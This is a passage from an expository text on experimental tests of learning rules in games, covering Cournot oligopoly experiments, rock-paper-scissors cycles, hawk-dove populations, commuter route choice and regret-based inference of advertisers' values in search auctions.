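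The parameter ρ separates accumulating payoffs from averaging them. Its estimates ranged from 0 to φ, so the data did not settle which one people do. The combined model generally fitted better than either of its special cases, although belief-based models did better in some constant-sum games.

A model with this many parameters can fit many patterns, so testing its predictions on new games is especially informative. In *The Economics of Learning Models*, Ho, Camerer and Chong replace the main parameters with functions of a player's experience, leaving only one to estimate. Across seven games, this version predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original model, and reliably better than a one-parameter equilibrium with noisy choices. They also propose measuring a theory's value by how much more people would have earned by following its recommendations.

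### Cournot markets that should explode

With four firms and linear demand and costs, full best responses push Cournot output further from equilibrium every round. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested this in an experiment where 48 people played 40 rounds in 12 groups of four. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. In six groups, players could change their output every round. In the other six, each player had to keep the previous output with probability 1/3, which in theory is enough to make best-response play converge.

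The experiment was designed to make best responding easy. Participants knew demand and costs, learned the others' total output after each round, and had a calculator with a button that showed the most profitable reply to any total. If each of the four firms moved all the way to its best response every round, total output would eventually alternate between 0 and 198.

This did not happen. Over the last 20 rounds, average total output was 84.0 in groups that could always adjust and 82.6 in the others, compared with 79.2 at equilibrium. In both treatments, output varied significantly less in the second half than in the first.

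In the groups that could always adjust, only 5% of individual choices went exactly to the best response to the previous round. About 57% stayed put or went part of the way, 17% overshot it, and 21% moved in the opposite direction. Fictitious play fit worse, as about half of the changes moved away from its target.

Huck and colleagues then estimated how much each change in output depended on three targets. In the same groups, the weight was 0.43 on the best response, 0.32 on the other firms' average output, and close to zero on fictitious play. A step of 0.43 toward the best response is well below 0.8, the limit for convergence with four firms. The experiment therefore supports partial best response combined with imitation over full best response.

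Total output alone could not have shown this. A step of 0.43 multiplies any deviation in total output by −0.07 from one round to the next, and imitating the average doesn't change the total. The measured autocorrelation was −0.04, but players who jump straight to equilibrium with random errors would produce an autocorrelation of zero, and fictitious play approaches zero in later rounds. In the groups with forced delays, both of these rules predict about 0.33, against a measured 0.39. The changes in individual output count against fictitious play, but the regression is a weaker test of equilibrium tracking because it did not include equilibrium output as a target.

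Huck and colleagues discuss two other Cournot experiments that are relevant to that rule. Cox and Walker studied duopolies in which best-response play should converge in one treatment but not the other. Play settled at the theoretically stable equilibrium and was almost never near the unstable one. Players who track equilibrium would have converged in both treatments, so this result favours best response. Rassenti and co-authors ran markets with five firms whose costs differed substantially. Total output converged, but individual firms' output did not.

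### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

Cycles are a sharper test because equilibrium tracking moves straight to its target and never circles it. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) ran 11 sessions with eight people each. Each person could choose any mixture of the three actions and played against the average strategy of the other seven. A coloured map on the screen showed what each mixture would currently earn.

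In the stable game, a win paid 60, 60 or 30 points more than a tie, depending on the pair of actions, and a loss paid 12, 12 or 6 points less. The unstable game swapped the sizes of the gains and losses. Both games had the same equilibrium, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and a payoff of 48 points. The table shows what the continuous-time rules predict.

| Rule | Stable game | Unstable game |
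|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium tracking | Straight to equilibrium | Straight to equilibrium |
| Best response | Spirals in to equilibrium | Approaches a triangular cycle |
| Logit | Settles at the logit equilibrium | Smaller cycle if ε is below about 5.6 points, otherwise settles |
| Replicator | Spirals in to equilibrium | Spirals out to the boundary |

When players could adjust continuously, play circled in both games in the direction that best response predicts, and it changed direction when the experimenters reversed the order in which the actions beat each other. Cycles were larger in the unstable game, but always smaller than the triangular cycle, whose average squared distance from equilibrium is 0.187. Cycles of this size fit the logit update with a fairly high noise level. They are evidence against the replicator, whose cycles should have grown until they reached the boundary.

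The direction of the cycles alone would not have distinguished best response from the replicator. Biggar and Papadimitriou showed that this problem is general in games with finitely many players, since a cycle is stable under one rule exactly when it is stable under the other. To tell the rules apart, we need the size or timing of the cycles, or the path that leads to them.

None of the continuous-time rules in the table explains why cycles also persisted in the stable game. The cycles shrank over time, but even in later periods play stayed about 0.10 from equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that cycles may persist even in a stable game if players adjust in steps above some critical size. Across treatments, the distance from equilibrium rose roughly in line with the step size the researchers expected. A similar effect keeps drivers on two roads moving around the equilibrium when they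 use a constant step.

The time averages were much less informative. In the unstable game with slow continuous adjustment, players used the three actions 23%, 28% and 49% of the time, which is close to equilibrium, but statistical tests rejected the exact equilibrium frequencies in every treatment. Average payoffs in the unstable games were between 48.8 and 50.7 points, above the equilibrium payoff of 48 and below the triangular cycle's 51.1.

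In one treatment, players clicked on a target mixture and the software moved them gradually toward it, taking ten seconds to go from one pure strategy to another. The clear cycles in that treatment therefore show that people chose targets close to best responses, but not that they would have moved slowly on their own. When changes took effect immediately, cycles were faster and more jagged. When everyone chose at the same time in nine-second rounds, the stable game showed no consistent direction of rotation.

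### Who meets whom, and which road they take

In the two-commuter example, best response and exponential weights both depend on whether players form one population or have separate roles. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports an experiment on a similar contrast in the hawk-dove game, in which a player does best by being aggressive against someone who yields and yielding to someone who is aggressive. Play came close to the mixed equilibrium when everyone belonged to one population. When the experimenters split the same people into two populations that played only against each other, play moved clearly toward an unequal equilibrium in which one side is aggressive and the other yields.

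Equilibrium tracking could reproduce both outcomes only if the modeller selected a different equilibrium for each case. Best response and the replicator predict the difference without that selection. The result is good evidence for payoff-based adjustment, but it doesn't distinguish between these two rules.

Route choice is closer to the two-road example. Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters Route Choice Behaviour*, had groups of 18 people choose repeatedly between a main road and a side road. The average numbers on each road were very near equilibrium, but traffic kept fluctuating until the end. Fluctuations were smaller when people saw the travel times on both roads instead of only their own. After a slow trip, some people tended to switch roads and others to stay. A simulation in which people add up past payoffs reproduced the main results, which favours rules with accumulated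 scores, like exponential weights, over a smooth move to equilibrium. However, the simulated people learn only from payoffs they received, while standard exponential weights also uses the payoffs of actions not taken.

### Inferring bidders' values from low regret

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually don't know players' payoffs. An advertiser who bids for space next to search results knows what a click is worth, but an outsider sees only the bids. Researchers have traditionally assumed equilibrium and worked out which value per click would make the observed bid optimal. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that the bidder has low regret, meaning that no fixed bid would have earned much more over the whole period than the bids actually made.

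Suppose that an advertiser's actual bids won 0.10 clicks per auction on average and cost 0.05. A higher fixed bid would have won 0.12 clicks at a cost of 0.08, and a lower one 0.06 clicks at a cost of 0.02. Let v be the value of a click and ε_r the regret we allow per auction. Neither alternative would have been better by more than ε_r if

0.02v ≤ 0.03 + ε_r and 0.04v ≥ 0.03 − ε_r.

With no regret, v must lie between 0.75 and 1.5. With a regret of 0.01, it can lie between 0.5 and 2. If the higher bid had cost only 0.06, no v would give zero regret, because the first condition would require v ≤ 0.5 and the second v ≥ 0.75. The smallest regret at which both conditions can hold is 0.0033, which gives v = 0.67. An analyst can use this as a point estimate, though Nekipelov and colleagues minimise regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned.

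They applied the method to nine advertiser accounts on Microsoft's Bing search engine over one week. They chose accounts that changed bids often, since these were likely to use bidding software. In each account, almost 30% of the listings were compatible with virtually no regret. For the others, relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated value.

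These regret figures are the lowest that any constant value could produce, so the advertisers' true regret may have been higher. Testing the method requires data with known values. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, used an experiment with 120 people in groups of five. Each group played 1,500 simulated ad auctions over 25 minutes. The experimenters assigned the values per click, which were between 21 and 45 coins.

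People changed their bids more often as time went on, even in auctions whose payment rule made it optimal to bid one's true value regardless of what others did. But their regret fell, and in the second half of the session they earned 10 to 20% less than the best fixed bid would have.

The researchers then estimated the values as though they didn't know them. The errors below are root-mean-square averages, expressed as a percentage of the true value.

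| Payment rule | Method of estimation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful bidding is optimal | Low regret | 23.4% |
| Truthful bidding is optimal | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Each winner pays the lowest bid that keeps their position | Low regret | 25.5% |
| Each winner pays the lowest bid that keeps their position | Best response to the distribution of others' bids | 28.9% |
| Each winner pays the lowest bid that keeps their position | Equilibrium in every auction | 30.6% |

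The only difference that was statistically significant at the 5% level was between the first and last of the three methods under the second payment rule. Assuming low regret thus worked at least as well as assuming equilibrium, and it is a weaker assumption. Under the second payment rule, bids fitted the equilibrium conditions without correction in only 13% of the auctions.

Losses varied widely around the average. Bidders with the highest value lost less than 6% relative to the best fixed bid, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. Bidders with low values tended to bid too much, apparently because they kept trying to win positions that were not worth the price to them. In auctions where each winner paid the lowest bid that kept their position, all three methods tended to overestimate the lowest values. Since the experimenters assigned values at random, the difference in losses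 came from the assigned values rather than the bidders' personal characteristics.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) presents this method as a relaxation of the traditional equilibrium approach, because equilibrium play also has low regret. This generality makes the method useful for estimating values but poor at identifying learning rules. Exponential weights guarantees low regret, and a best-responding player may also have low regret in many games. Bids in the experiment kept changing, which is evidence against settled equilibrium, but the remaining rules are hard to tell apart.

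### Estimates depend on the players and on the screen

A parameter estimated in one experiment may not apply to another. The logit noise level ε is measured in units of payoff, so if all payoffs double, ε must double and η must halve to produce the same choices. A noise level of 5 points is small when payoffs differ by 60 points and large when they differ by 6.

The feedback players receive also affects which rule fits. Someone who sees only their own payoff can't calculate what other actions would have earned, so a low estimate of δ may reflect missing information instead of a lack of interest. Giving players a map of current payoffs or a best-response calculator makes some rules much easier to follow than others. An analyst should fit the rule to the information players had, and be careful about applying the estimates to drivers or firms that see less.

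The Cournot weights of 0.43 and 0.32 could mean that everyone partly best responds and partly imitates, or that some players do one and some the other. These two explanations can have different consequences if the mix of players changes. Estimating parameters separately for each player helps distinguish them, but with 40 rounds per person the estimates are often imprecise.

### Imitation and foresight

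A common objection to all three rules is that people also copy others and think ahead. The evidence for imitation is strong in Cournot markets. *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997) reports an experiment that varied what participants knew. Some participants copied successful firms when they had the information to do so, which made markets more competitive. Others followed a best-response process.

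Imitating the most successful firm pushes total output past the equilibrium because all firms receive the same price. As long as that price is above cost, the firm that produces most earns most, so others copy it. A model of imitation must specify whom people copy, because copying the average, as in the 2002 experiment, only brings firms' outputs closer together.

Foresight can become important when the same few players meet for a long time. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013) followed markets of two or three firms for 1,200 rounds. Participants did not know the payoff function, but saw every firm's output and profit. Within 50 rounds, output had risen enough to bring the price close to cost. After about 100 rounds, output began to fall, passed the Nash equilibrium and eventually reached collusive levels, at which firms earn more by jointly holding back production.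 A 50-round experiment would have missed this fall. Fitted models suggest that participants first imitated the most profitable rival and later changed to other behaviour.

None of the three rules predicts this sequence. Best response and equilibrium tracking would at most lead firms to the Nash equilibrium, and neither gives them a reason to cut output together below the equilibrium level.

Other experiments found little sign of such foresight. In the four-firm markets, total output stayed slightly above equilibrium for 40 rounds, whereas collusion would have lowered it to 49.5. In the ad auctions where each winner paid the lowest bid that kept their position, a bidder could in principle have timed their bids to earn more than any fixed bid would have. None of the 60 participants did so over the second half of the session.

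The incentive to think ahead can still be large. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a result by Braverman and co-authors in which a buyer uses a common type of learning rule that mostly avoids actions with poor average payoffs so far. A seller who understands the rule can set prices over time to take all of the buyer's gains from trade. These rules therefore need the most care when one player is much larger or better informed than the rest, or when a few players expect to meet many times.
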